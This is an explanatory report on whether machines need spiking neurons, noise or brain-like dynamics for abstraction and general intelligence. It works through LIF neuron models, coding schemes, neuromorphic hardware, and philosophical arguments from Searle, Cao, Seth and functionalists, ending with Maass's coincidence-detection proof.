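# Are spiking neurons, noise or brain-like dynamics needed for abstraction and general intelligence?

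## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Most neurons in the brain signal to one another with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses of roughly the same size and shape that a neuron either sends or does not send. The units in the artificial neural networks behind current AI systems instead pass numbers to each other in discrete steps, and the same input gives the same numbers each time unless a programmer adds randomness. Some researchers think machines will not form abstractions, or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), until they compute more like brains do. Others think conventional networks trained at a large enough scale are already sufficient or soon will be.

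### Three versions of the claim

The claim has three versions. In the first, a machine needs spiking neurons, meaning units that send discrete pulses, for abstraction and general intelligence. In the second, it needs noise, meaning variation in its signals that the input does not determine. In the third, it needs brain-like dynamics, meaning activity that evolves over time through feedback, oscillation or several time scales.

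Advocates of spiking neurons seldom argue that intelligence strictly requires them. Clark (2017), in *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, reported the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that learning why neurons spike could lead to smart systems that store more information more efficiently. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, goes further and puts binary signals between neurons first in his list of how a biologically plausible AGI would work, ahead of local learning rules and a constantly updated model of the world. Yet he allows that synthetic intelligence may diverge from biology, and he defends imitating brains as an engineering strategy. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) uses the word "necessary", but for biological inspiration in general. Izhikevich (2025), in *Spiking Manifesto*, argues mainly from energy. He says current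 AI models are a thousand times less efficient than the brain and offers spikes as a way to close the gap. A machine that wastes energy may still be intelligent, so his argument is more about how much energy intelligence needs than about whether it is possible without spikes.

Some papers make stronger claims about noise. Palmer and O'Shea (2015), in *Solving difficult problems creatively*, argued that creative thought combines low-energy processing, made noisy by heat in the neurons, with deterministic processing that uses more energy. *Human Creativity and Consciousness* (2020) suggests, as plausible speculation, that strictly deterministic machines will never replicate human intelligence. It also appeals to quantum effects in the brain, so even if its conclusion were right, noise alone might not be the reason.

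The clearest recent source for the dynamics version is *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025), by Darlow, Regan and colleagues. They argue that time should be central to AI if machines are eventually to rival or surpass human brains. They concede that this effort can seem pointless when networks without such dynamics perform so well, but reply that human intelligence is more flexible and learns from less data. Their own network, the Continuous Thought Machine, runs through a series of internal steps even when its input is a single still image. Each unit applies its own small learned function to a short history of the signals that have reached it. The network's working representation is the degree to which pairs of units rise and fall together over those steps. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), a follow-up, describes these quantities as pairwise correlations over time. The units do not send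 spikes, and the steps are discrete despite the network's name.

A network can have dynamics without spikes, and it can have spikes without noise. Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, defines a deterministic spiking unit, which fires whenever its voltage reaches a threshold, and a noisy one, whose voltage determines only the probability of firing. Real synapses often fail to pass on a spike, apparently at random, but Intel's engineers left this noise out of Loihi, their spiking research chip, according to a company blog post by MaryT_Intel, *Exploring Neuromorphic Computing for AI*.

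Many networks use noise without spikes. Dropout, a standard technique for training conventional networks, switches off a random selection of units at each training step. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* gives synaptic failure as dropout's biological counterpart. The computer usually makes the selection with pseudorandom numbers, which look random but are computed from a starting value by a deterministic rule. A network can also have spikes with almost no dynamics. In the feedforward form of Izhikevich's method, every neuron in a layer fires exactly once, the order of the spikes selects rows in a set of look-up tables, and the rows add up to the spike times of the next layer. This form has no feedback or oscillations. Because the three properties can occur separately, evidence for one version of the claim is not evidence for the other two.

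### Conventional units and spiking units

A unit in a conventional network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a nonlinear function *f*:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

One common choice of *f*, the rectifier, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and no bias, the sum and the output are both 0.4. If the signs of both weights are reversed, the sum is −0.4 and the output is 0. Without a nonlinearity like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights. The unit itself keeps nothing from one input to the next.

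The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron (LIF), the standard simple spiking unit, does keep something, namely a voltage. Incoming current raises the voltage while a leak pulls it back toward a resting value. When the voltage reaches the threshold, the unit sends a spike and resets. Gebhardt, Ororbia and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics*, give the rule as a differential equation for the voltage *v*. With the leak coefficient at its usual value of 1, it reads:

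$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = -(v - v_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I$$

Here *I* is the input current, *R* is the neuron's resistance, and τ (tau) is a time constant. A larger τ makes the voltage respond more slowly. The first term on the right is the leak, which grows as the voltage moves away from rest. The second is the effect of the input. The model describes whether and when a spike occurs, but not its shape.

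For example, suppose the unit has a resting voltage of −70 millivolts (mV), a threshold of −50 mV, a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms) and a resistance of 5 megaohms. These values all lie within the typical biological ranges that Gebhardt and colleagues list. Suppose also that the unit starts at rest, returns to rest after each spike, and receives a constant current of 5 nanoamperes (nA). The push *RI* is then 25 mV, so without a threshold the voltage would climb from −70 toward −45 mV.

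In the first millisecond it rises by about 25/20, or 1.25 mV. In the second it rises by only 1.19 mV, because the leak has begun to work against the input. After 20 ms it stands near −54 mV. It crosses −50 mV at about 32 ms, the unit fires, the voltage drops back to −70 mV, and the climb starts again. The result is one spike every 32 ms, or 31 a second. Solving the equation gives the interval *T* between spikes for any constant input whose push exceeds the 20 mV between rest and threshold:

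$$T = \tau \ln\frac{RI}{RI - 20\ \text{mV}}$$

| Input current | Push (*RI*) | Time to first spike | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nA | 15 mV | never fires; voltage levels off at −55 mV | 0 |
| 5 nA | 25 mV | 32.2 ms | 31 |
| 6 nA | 30 mV | 22.0 ms | 46 |
| 8 nA | 40 mV | 13.9 ms | 72 |
| 12 nA | 60 mV | 8.1 ms | 123 |

A real neuron also has a refractory period, a few milliseconds after each spike when it cannot fire again. This would lower the rates somewhat, especially those at the bottom of the table.

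The rate stays at zero until the current passes 4 nA and then climbs, nearly in a straight line at higher currents. This curve is close to the shape of the rectifier, which is why neuroscientists can read the output of a conventional unit as a neuron's firing rate, with the individual spikes averaged out. The time to the first spike also carries the same information about the input, because the unit fires sooner when the current is stronger.

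### Rate codes and temporal codes

A rate code carries information in the number of spikes in a period, and a temporal code carries it in their exact timing. The two codes differ in how long a receiver has to wait. Suppose a neuron fires 31 times a second for an input of 5 nA and 46 times a second for 6 nA. A receiver using the rate must count spikes for long enough to tell these rates apart, and in a tenth of a second it would count three spikes in one case and four in the other. A receiver using timing can distinguish the inputs at the first spike if it has a common starting moment to measure from.

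Maass based his case for spike timing on the speed of human vision. People can classify a visual pattern in about 100 ms, although the signal passes through at least ten stages of neurons between the retina and the temporal lobe. These neurons usually fire fewer than 100 times a second, so sampling the firing rate of one neuron would take 20 to 30 ms, and doing this at ten stages in a row would take longer than the time available. *On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) still uses this argument, citing the speed of object recognition in primates as its reason for locating the code in spike times. The argument counts against slow averaging over a single neuron. It has less force against a rate code spread over a population, because a receiver with several hundred inputs that carry the same signal can count spikes across the whole group within a few milliseconds.

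Izhikevich makes a different argument for spike timing, based on capacity. If 60 neurons each fire once in some interval and only the number of spikes counts, every neuron has the value 1 and there is a single possible pattern. If the order counts, there are 60 factorial patterns, more than the number of particles in the visible universe. The comparison is a little unfair to conventional networks, whose units can take values other than 1. Sixty units with real-valued outputs can also be ordered from largest to smallest in 60 factorial ways, and Izhikevich grants that one can write the spike times as a list of 60 numbers. He replies that people who treat the list as activations multiply it by matrices, whereas his method compares spike times in pairs and looks up the result, which he expects to need far less computation. Any real system would have to time its spikes precisely enough for their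 order to survive noise.

Overmann advocates spiking networks but gives timing only a supporting role. He works with population codes, in which information is represented by which small set of neurons, out of thousands, is active at about the same moment. Timing helps bring the members of a set together, but he thinks pure temporal coding is unlikely to play a fundamental role in memory or symbolic thought. He values spikes because they are all-or-none and sparse. A network of simple on-off units that updates in discrete steps could have both properties without modelling voltages or timing within a step.

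### Algorithms, chips and transformers

A spiking algorithm is a procedure that any computer can run. The LIF example above can run on a laptop, which stores the voltage as a number and each spike as a 1 in a row of zeros. Neuromorphic hardware means chips whose circuits are laid out to run neuron-like units directly, usually with memory beside computation. Oliver Rhodes, who works on such systems, described two of their principles to Scallan (2026) in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*. Processors stay idle until a spike arrives, so they use little energy when there are no spikes. The machine also keeps information close to where it uses it, which saves the energy an ordinary computer uses to move data between memory and processor. Examples include Loihi and SpiNNaker, a supercomputer designed at the University of Manchester.

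Algorithm and hardware can vary separately. For example, Izhikevich's look-up tables are a spiking method, but he proposes a new kind of hardware for them, distinct from both graphics processors and traditional neuromorphic systems. An energy saving measured on a neuromorphic chip therefore depends on both the algorithm and the chip, and it does not show that the network can compute or learn anything that a conventional one cannot.

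The most important conventional network in this dispute is the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and tags each list with its position in the sequence. In every layer, an operation called attention scores how strongly each token relates to the others and mixes their lists accordingly. Conventional units like those described above then process each list. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks one, often using pseudorandom numbers, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer input. The Transmitter's essay stresses that this is very unlike a brain, since a transformer gets token order from position tags, uses the growing text in place of a working memory and has no internal dynamics for tracking time. A chatbot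 asked to wait ten seconds before answering cannot do so without using an outside program.

### Abstraction, AGI and "true intelligence"

Abstraction means forming a representation that drops irrelevant detail and still applies to new cases. For example, someone who has only ever opened doors with metal keys soon treats a hotel's plastic card as a key. Their idea of a key loses the metal, teeth and turning but keeps "the thing I carry that lets me through this door". Researchers test abstraction with puzzles much like the following one, which uses coloured grids. In each of three solved examples, the left-hand grid holds several shapes and the right-hand grid holds only the largest, which happens to be blue. The test grid has a small blue square and a large red cross. To solve it, one must have learned "keep the largest" rather than "keep the blue one".

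*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) describes one view of intelligence as the capacity to compress complicated data into simpler, abstract representations. Compression drops detail, but abstraction also requires that what remains applies to new cases. A program can shrink a photograph to a tenth of its size without learning anything that would help with the next photograph.

In this report, AGI means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, and some researchers reject this one because it is based only on results. They often object that a machine might pass every test and still lack "true intelligence", a phrase with several meanings.

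If general intelligence means performance, then a conventional network that did what people can do would have it, and that one network would refute the spike, noise and dynamics versions of the claim. Overmann instead measures true intelligence by how quickly a system picks up any new skill, because he thinks children have the same general intelligence as adults and merely know less. He concedes that a combination of existing approaches might pass AGI benchmarks, so he is objecting to how conventional networks learn. Experiments can still test that objection by counting how many examples a system needs to learn a new skill.

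"True intelligence" can also mean that a machine understands or is conscious, regardless of what it does. The Transmitter's essay touches on this sense when it asks what would happen to a supposedly conscious program if its computer slowed to one cycle a year. According to the essay, most theories of consciousness seem to assume activity that flows in continuous time, which would count against sentience in a digital computer. The essay still concludes that the brain is not the only possible source of intelligence. These positions are compatible because doubting that a machine is conscious does not settle what it can do. No test score could show whether a machine has true intelligence in this sense, and if someone defines the phrase to include brain-like processing, the claim is true by definition.

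### From all-or-none neurons to NeuroAI

The idea of the neuron as an on-off device is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device and showed that networks of such "all-or-none" neurons could perform simple calculations. Their neurons had no voltage that builds up and leaks away. Maass traces models with that feature to work by Louis Lapicque in 1907, while Gebhardt and colleagues credit the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) equations to a 1965 paper. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt proposed that networks store information in adjustable weights, and Overmann sees the transformer as a direct descendant of his perceptron.

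In the 1980s Carver Mead, who helped found the methods for packing very large numbers of transistors onto a chip, proposed that engineers model their designs on how biological neurons work. This approach is now called neuromorphic computing. Mead's maxim, "Let time represent itself", refers to the way the moment a signal arrives in a brain is itself part of the computation, whereas a computer ordinarily stores time as a number.

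Spiking networks are called the third generation of neural networks, a label that comes from a 1997 paper by Maass, which sorted networks by their units. The first generation uses McCulloch–Pitts neurons, which give only digital output. The second uses units with continuous outputs, which can be trained by gradient descent (repeated small changes to the weights that reduce the error). The third uses spiking neurons. Maass supported the label with proofs that, for certain functions, spiking networks need fewer units than networks of the first two generations. The third generation has not replaced the second, although the word "generation" suggests that it would. The transformer belongs to the second by Maass's criteria, because it has continuous outputs and is trained by gradient descent. *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (2026) still uses the label and bases it on the theoretical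 advantage of precise spike timing.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much spikes matter. According to MaryT_Intel's post, influential researchers at a workshop titled "Why Spikes" at the Cosyne neuroscience conference, including Peter Latham, preferred to model neural activity with continuous rates. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation with Professor Anthony Zador* (2019), Zador said that discrete spikes at particular moments are important to how brains process information, but that spikes in the artificial spiking networks of the time generally seemed "more like a bug than a feature".

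Interest has revived under the name NeuroAI, which Gebhardt and colleagues define as artificial intelligence motivated by neuroscience. The label covers work with different aims, including spiking networks for cheap hardware and models that help explain the brain. It also covers sceptical work, such as an essay in The Transmitter's "NeuroAI" series that predicts neuroscience and AI will continue to diverge.

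## What it would mean for spikes or noise to be needed

Researchers who write that intelligent machines need spikes, noise or brain-like dynamics could mean any of four things. They may mean that no machine without the property could compute what general intelligence requires. They may mean that other machines could compute it, but only with more hardware, time or energy than anyone could supply. They may mean that other machines could run the right program, but training would never produce that program from the data that exist. Or they may mean that nothing without the property would count as intelligent by definition, however well it performed.

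### How to test each claim

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | A proof that networks without the property cannot compute some function that general intelligence requires | A proof that they can, or one such network that does everything people can do |
| Cost | A proof that every alternative takes unaffordable amounts of hardware, time or energy | One alternative that does the same job on an affordable budget |
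| Learning | Evidence that systems without the property always need more examples than exist, whatever else designers change | One alternative that learns the same skills from available data |
| Definition | An argument that intelligence partly consists in having the property | An argument that intelligence consists in something else, such as what a system can do |

A claim that spikes or noise are needed for computation, efficiency or learning is much easier to refute than to establish, because it covers every alternative, including designs that nobody has tried. If today's transformers fail a test of abstraction, another network without spikes might still pass it, and a single such pass would show that the test does not require spikes. Claims about efficiency and learning can also go out of date as budgets grow and training methods improve.

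Dan Goodman, who leads a spiking-network group at Imperial College London, rejects the claim about computation. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 183 Dan Goodman* (2024), he pointed out that spiking and conventional networks are both universal function approximators, which means that a large enough network of either kind can get as close as needed to any function in a very broad class. He therefore did not expect anyone to find a task that only one kind can do. He thought the open question was whether some tasks take far fewer resources with spikes, and imagined one that would need 100,000 times as many neurons in a conventional network. A gap that large could make spikes necessary in practice.

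But Goodman admitted that he knew of no case yet where spiking networks are definitely better. He suspected that researchers lack the mathematics to find one, because spikes are discrete events in continuous time, and neither the tools for discrete systems nor those for continuous ones fit them. He also thought researchers were more likely to find such a case in problems where time matters, such as driving, than in still images.

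The claim about learning is hard to test cleanly. Suppose a spiking network learns a skill from 100 examples and a conventional one needs 10,000. The spiking network may also have feedback connections and a different learning rule, so to credit the spikes, an experimenter would have to give the conventional network everything except the spikes and see whether the gap remained. Noise is easier to isolate, since the experimenter can switch off the random number generator without changing anything else. Comparisons between people and machines are the hardest to control, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how many training examples that is worth.

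### The argument from the only known example

A common reason for thinking that machines need spikes or noise is simply that brains have them. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains are the only undisputed example of general intelligence.
2. Human brains signal with spikes, and their signals are noisy.
3. Any general intelligence must have whatever features the only known example has.
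4. Therefore any general intelligence must have spikes and noise.

The word "undisputed" makes Premise 1 safe, but the premise becomes circular if critics dispute every capable machine because it has no spikes.

Premise 2 is true but incomplete. Some circuits clearly depend on spikes, such as Goodman's example of the circuit that locates sounds using the timing of individual spikes. The noise is also real. According to MaryT_Intel's post, only about 25 percent of spikes get across a synapse in some brain regions. But nerve cells also compute with graded signals, which are voltages that vary smoothly. In the vertebrate retina, the light-sensitive cells and most of the cells they send signals to use graded signals to adjust for brightness and pick out contrast. Spikes appear mainly in the last layer, the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve.

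Premise 3 is the weak one, and people who use the argument seldom state it. If it were true, an intelligent machine would also have to be warm, wet and pinkish-grey and run on glucose, because human brains are and do. Anyone who singles out spikes has to give a reason to think they contribute to intelligence itself, and not just to running it in living tissue.

One way to look for such a reason is to compare species. Spikes also occur outside intelligent animals. Insects have them, and MaryT_Intel's post adds amoebas, bacteria that coordinate the growth of a film, and trees, in which a single spike can last for minutes. Spikes are therefore not what sets human brains apart, but intelligence may still require them, just as every intelligent animal needs oxygen even though many animals that are not very intelligent need it too.

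Evolution also favoured spikes for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A neuron's output fibre, its axon, is a leaky cable, and a graded voltage fades as it travels. If the voltage falls to 37 percent of its size with every millimetre, less than 0.005 percent remains after a centimetre. A spike does not fade, because the membrane regenerates it along the way. This would explain why many cells in the retina use graded signals while the ganglion cells use spikes. The retina is only a fraction of a millimetre thick, but the ganglion cells have to reach the brain several centimetres away. Engineered systems can send a number that far without spikes.

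Spikes may also save energy. MaryT_Intel argues in a post that when sending a signal takes more energy than staying silent, a sender gets the most information per joule by being active less than half the time. Suppose that in each time slot a spike uses 10 units of energy and silence uses 1. A neuron that spikes in half the slots can convey 1 bit per slot using an average of 5.5 units, or 0.18 bits per unit. If it spikes in one slot out of six, it can convey only 0.65 bits per slot, but it uses an average of 2.5 units, or 0.26 bits per unit.

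The post offers a similar explanation for unreliable synapses. The most energy-efficient level of activity in a brain can be so low that each spike carries less than one bit, which may be why so many spikes never cross the synapse. Loihi's circuits are most efficient at a different level of activity, so the chip has no such failures. If this explanation is right, this kind of noise saves energy in cells, and a machine that uses energy differently does not need to copy it.

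Some spikes may help keep neurons healthy. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, cites a study by Chintaluri and Vogels in which certain spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. He uses the finding to argue that a neuron's signalling is inseparable from its metabolism. This protection is also a reason for brains to spike that doesn't apply to silicon chips.

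None of this proves that spikes are only for transport, economy and maintenance. Goodman told Brain Inspired that because spikes are definitely there, sceptics should have to show that they are unimportant. That is reasonable for a scientist explaining the brain, but an engineer wants to know whether there is another way to get the same result.

Engineers often answer that aircraft fly without flapping their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, replies that the Wright brothers studied birds closely. Engineers could sensibly stop copying birds, it argues, only once they had aerodynamics, which applies to both birds and planes. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so the essay concludes that AI moved away from neuroscience too early. This is an argument about research strategy, and the essay allows that engineers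 could in principle succeed without such a theory. The lack of a theory also weakens the case for singling out spikes, because we would need one to know which features of the brain matter.

### The simulation reply

An ordinary computer runs a spiking network by advancing its equations in small steps. For the LIF neuron, each step of length Δ*t* changes the voltage as follows:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\left[-(v - v_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I\right]$$

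When the neuron fires, the program adds to the input of every neuron it connects to. To include noise, the program adds a pseudorandom number at each step. With an input of 5 nanoamperes, the neuron described earlier first spikes at 32.19 ms in the exact solution. The program places that spike at 30 ms with steps of 5 ms, at 32 ms with steps of 1 ms, and at 32.2 ms with steps of 0.1 ms. A programmer can get more accuracy by making the steps smaller.

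A machine therefore does not need spiking hardware. The simulation still contains a spiking algorithm, but each step consists only of sums, products and comparisons. A conventional network that can store its state could in principle do these too, which also counts against the claim that spikes are needed for computation.

#### The objection from cost

A simulation that is possible in principle may need too much computation to run in practice. The amount needed depends on the level of detail. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and updating each one every 0.1 ms takes about 10<sup>15</sup> updates a second, with a few operations for each. The largest supercomputers perform more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so they could do the arithmetic for that many leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons, although delivering the spikes across some 100 trillion synapses is a harder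 problem.

Simulating the molecules would take far more computation. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. She writes that computation may be universal in theory, but a large enough gap in efficiency makes some simulations impossible in the time and space available.

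The objection is therefore strong if intelligence depends on molecular detail and fairly weak if LIF neurons capture what matters. It also applies only to machines that copy a brain, since a conventional network that does the same tasks by other means has no biological neurons to simulate.

Seth bases a related objection on what Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it outlasts any particular machine and gives the same result on the next one. This requires computers to use energy on constant error correction, which keeps every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. Seth argues that brains are too energy-efficient to be doing this, so if they compute at all, nobody can separate their computations from the tissue that performs them. If he is right, there is no program to copy out of a brain, but a different program on a different machine might still do the same tasks.

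#### The objection from analog physics

Digital computers work in discrete steps with numbers of limited precision, while voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously. Seth points out that a digital computer can generally only approximate continuous, random or chaotic processes. He adds that only the order of the steps matters in standard digital computation, whereas in a brain their exact timing may matter too.

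His most striking example is an experiment by Adrian Thompson, who used genetic algorithms (repeated variation and selection) to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the designs worked only because of where their components sat relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to fix by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. The experiment shows that an evolved system can exploit physical details that circuit diagrams leave out, and brains may well do the same. But the experiment does not show that the chips' tasks required those details, since another design might do the same job without them.

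Noise also limits how much continuous values can matter. If random fluctuations shift a neuron's voltage by a tenth of a millivolt, the neuron cannot rely on much finer differences. A standard 32-bit number represents voltages near −70 millivolts in steps of less than a hundred-thousandth of a millivolt. In a chaotic network, even rounding errors that small will eventually change which neurons fire and when, but so will the brain's own noise. A simulation only has to match what a brain might do and how likely each possibility is, and Seth accepts that computers can approximate random processes in this sense. It is therefore hard to argue both that intelligence depends on noise and that it depends on infinitely precise values.

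*Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* concludes that complex dynamics are not enough by themselves. It finds that idealized analog networks, which theorists have credited with "hypercomputational" abilities, have the same logical and symbolic gaps as current AI.

### Whether anything else would count as intelligence

The remaining claim is that a machine without the right biology would not count as intelligent, whatever it could do. The main opposing view is functionalism, which holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, pain is whatever state typically results from injury and leads to distress and attempts to make it stop. Functionalists have usually relied on multiple realizability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds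 can realize a single mental kind. If they are right, spiking neurons are one way to have a mind, and there may be others.

#### Searle on simulation

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers would pass for a native speaker's, but he would not understand any Chinese.

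Some critics suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the program with a system of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse. A man looks up which valves to turn, and the Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thought it absurd that the man, the pipes or the two together would understand Chinese. He argued that the pipes reproduce the pattern of firing but lack the brain's causal powers, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn anything.

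This argument does not support the case for spikes, because the pipes reproduce a brain's entire firing pattern and Searle still denies that they understand anything. If he is right, a simulated spiking network understands no more than a transformer does. He also does not think that only neurons can produce a mind. He considers whether some other chemistry could do so an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll.

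Searle is also writing about understanding, and his argument allows for a machine that does everything people can do and understands none of it. The man in his Chinese room answers questions as well as a native speaker does, and Searle grants that his desk adding machine can calculate.

#### Cao on replacing neurons

Functionalists often appeal to a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip gives the same outputs for the same inputs as the neuron it replaces, so the person behaves as before, and it is hard to see when the mind could have disappeared.

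Cao doubts that such chips are possible, because neurons do much more than receive and send spikes, and the more jobs a part has, the fewer materials can do all of them. Neurons release and respond to nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. They also use ATP, the cell's fuel, as a signal. A neuron also changes itself as it works, and Cao counts those changes among its outputs because they affect how it will respond in future.

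Her argument is about how the brain functions, and she sets consciousness aside. It makes the functionalists' assumption less safe, but it mainly concerns copies of a whole mind. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific abilities tested under restricted conditions, since far fewer of the brain's properties matter there. She also distinguishes an answer from the process behind it. A chess move is the same whether a player says it aloud or a screen displays it, but that does not mean the thinking behind it could run on any material. A definition of AGI based on results requires only the answers. But general intelligence lies between a narrow ability and a complete human mind, so her optimism about narrow abilities may not extend to it.

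If Cao is right, a network that copies only the brain's spikes leaves out much of what neurons do. Overmann, who wants to build AGI from brain-like binary signals, has to disagree with her. He sides with the functionalists on this point, holding that cognition emerges from large populations of neurons and does not depend on the molecular behaviour of single cells. He describes his core algorithm as a mathematical abstraction, independent of any material, that fits into 50 lines of code.

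#### Seth, Milinkovic and Aru

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he understands as the view that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He keeps this apart from intelligence, which he takes to be about what a system can do. His case against conscious AI rests partly on the difficulty of separating what brains do from what they are made of. In a computer, one can predict what a program will do without knowing anything about the electrons. Evolution did not design brains to have such a clean division, and it may be partly or wholly missing. (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and deny that any mathematical model of such a system could be adequate.)

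Seth notes that researchers can now measure how much the chemistry inside neurons adds to predictions based on their spikes. A model can safely leave the chemistry out if it adds nothing, but if it adds a lot, spikes alone are too coarse a description of what the brain is doing.

In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), Milinkovic and Aru propose biological computationalism, a position between functionalism and biological naturalism. In their view, the brain's computation has three properties: it mixes discrete events such as spikes with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, it has no clean boundary between algorithm and hardware, and the need to save energy shapes what it can represent and how it learns.

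They think that a synthetic mind might require a new kind of physical machine, but they do not say that only carbon-based life can have these properties. Their main subject is consciousness, although they sometimes extend the claim to "mind-like cognition". They accept that digital systems can become more capable. Adding spikes to a program would not satisfy them, because a spiking network on an ordinary computer still has a clean boundary between software and hardware.

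#### The functionalist reply

Functionalists answer Searle's rainstorm example by pointing out that, although a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, a simulated calculator really does add, as the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* on the forum LessWrong puts it. When a process produces information, a good enough simulation produces the same information. Proving a theorem or planning a journey looks more like adding than like raining, so the calculator example works well for intelligence in the sense of what a system can do. It settles much less about consciousness, because the two sides disagree about whether consciousness is a kind of computation.

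Functionalists can also question how much biological detail matters. Brains keep working through fevers, caffeine and the death of individual neurons, so a mind does not seem to depend on every detail of its chemistry. Cao cites the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the brain's stable patterns to a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air moving through it changes. But Cao doubts that such patterns could exist in a very different material. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* argues that a physical difference between a simulated process and a biological one does not by itself show that the biology is necessary, since both may perform a similar function. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, calls Seth's view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness but thinks that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things.

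The biological views could still matter for AGI if some forms of intelligence depend on consciousness. Seth thinks this is possible, although he also finds it plausible that no law of nature links the two. If some forms do depend on consciousness, a machine without it would do worse than people at certain tasks, or would need far more resources to match them, and experiments could look for this difference.

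## What spiking neurons can compute that other units cannot

Maass proved that some functions can be computed with far fewer spiking units than conventional ones, which is the strongest formal argument for spikes. The proofs use a temporal code in which each neuron fires at most once and its firing time represents a number.

### How a firing time can add up inputs

Maass, in *Noisy Spiking Neurons with Temporal Coding have more Computational Power*, started from the way incoming spikes shift the moment at which a neuron fires. Each one changes the neuron's voltage, and he assumed that the change at first grows in a straight line, at a rate given by the connection's weight. Suppose spikes arrive at times *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>n</sub> and are all still in this early phase when the voltage, measured from rest, reaches the threshold θ. The firing time *t* then follows from simple algebra:

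$$\sum_i w_i\,(t - t_i) = \theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\theta + \sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For example, suppose a neuron has a threshold of 20 mV and two inputs that raise its voltage by 3 and 1 mV per millisecond once their spikes arrive. If the spikes arrive at 2 ms and 6 ms, the neuron fires at (20 + 6 + 6)/4 = 8 ms. Delaying the first spike by 1 ms delays the firing by 0.75 ms, and delaying the second by 1 ms delays it by 0.25 ms. The firing time is a weighted average of the arrival times plus a constant, which is similar to the weighted sum in a conventional unit.

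Maass (1997), in *Fast sigmoidal networks via spiking neurons*, added helper neurons to undo the averaging and keep the result between two limits. This produced a spiking version of the sigmoidal unit, a conventional unit whose output levels off at both ends. Networks of these modules can simulate any feedforward sigmoidal network to any desired accuracy, even with noisy neurons, and the time needed depends only on the number of layers. Maass presented the method as a much faster alternative to counting spikes.

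Sigmoidal networks with one hidden layer are universal approximators, so spiking networks, which can simulate them, are too. Maass estimated that a spiking network with biologically realistic time constants would need about 15 ms to approximate any continuous function. The proof covers only inputs that arrive within a short time window.

### One neuron that detects coincidences

So far the spiking network has only matched the conventional one, but it does better on a function that Maass called CD<sub>n</sub>, for coincidence detection. The input is two lists of *n* bits, *x* and *y*, and the output is 1 if both lists have a 1 in the same position. For example, the output for *x* = (1, 0, 1) and *y* = (0, 1, 1) is 1 because both have a 1 in third place.

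A single spiking neuron can compute this. Each bit has its own input neuron, which fires at time zero if the bit is 1 and stays silent if it is 0. The two connections for a given position have the same delay, and different positions have delays far enough apart that their effects never overlap. Suppose each spike raises the voltage by 1 unit for 5 ms and the threshold is 1.5 units:

| Position | Delay of both connections | Spikes that arrive | Highest voltage |
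|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ms | one, from *x* | 1 |
| 2 | 11 ms | one, from *y* | 1 |
| 3 | 21 ms | two | 2, so the neuron fires |

The neuron fires when two spikes arrive together but not when one arrives alone. Its threshold is halfway between the effect of one spike and the combined effect of two, so small errors in timing, weights or threshold do not change the result.

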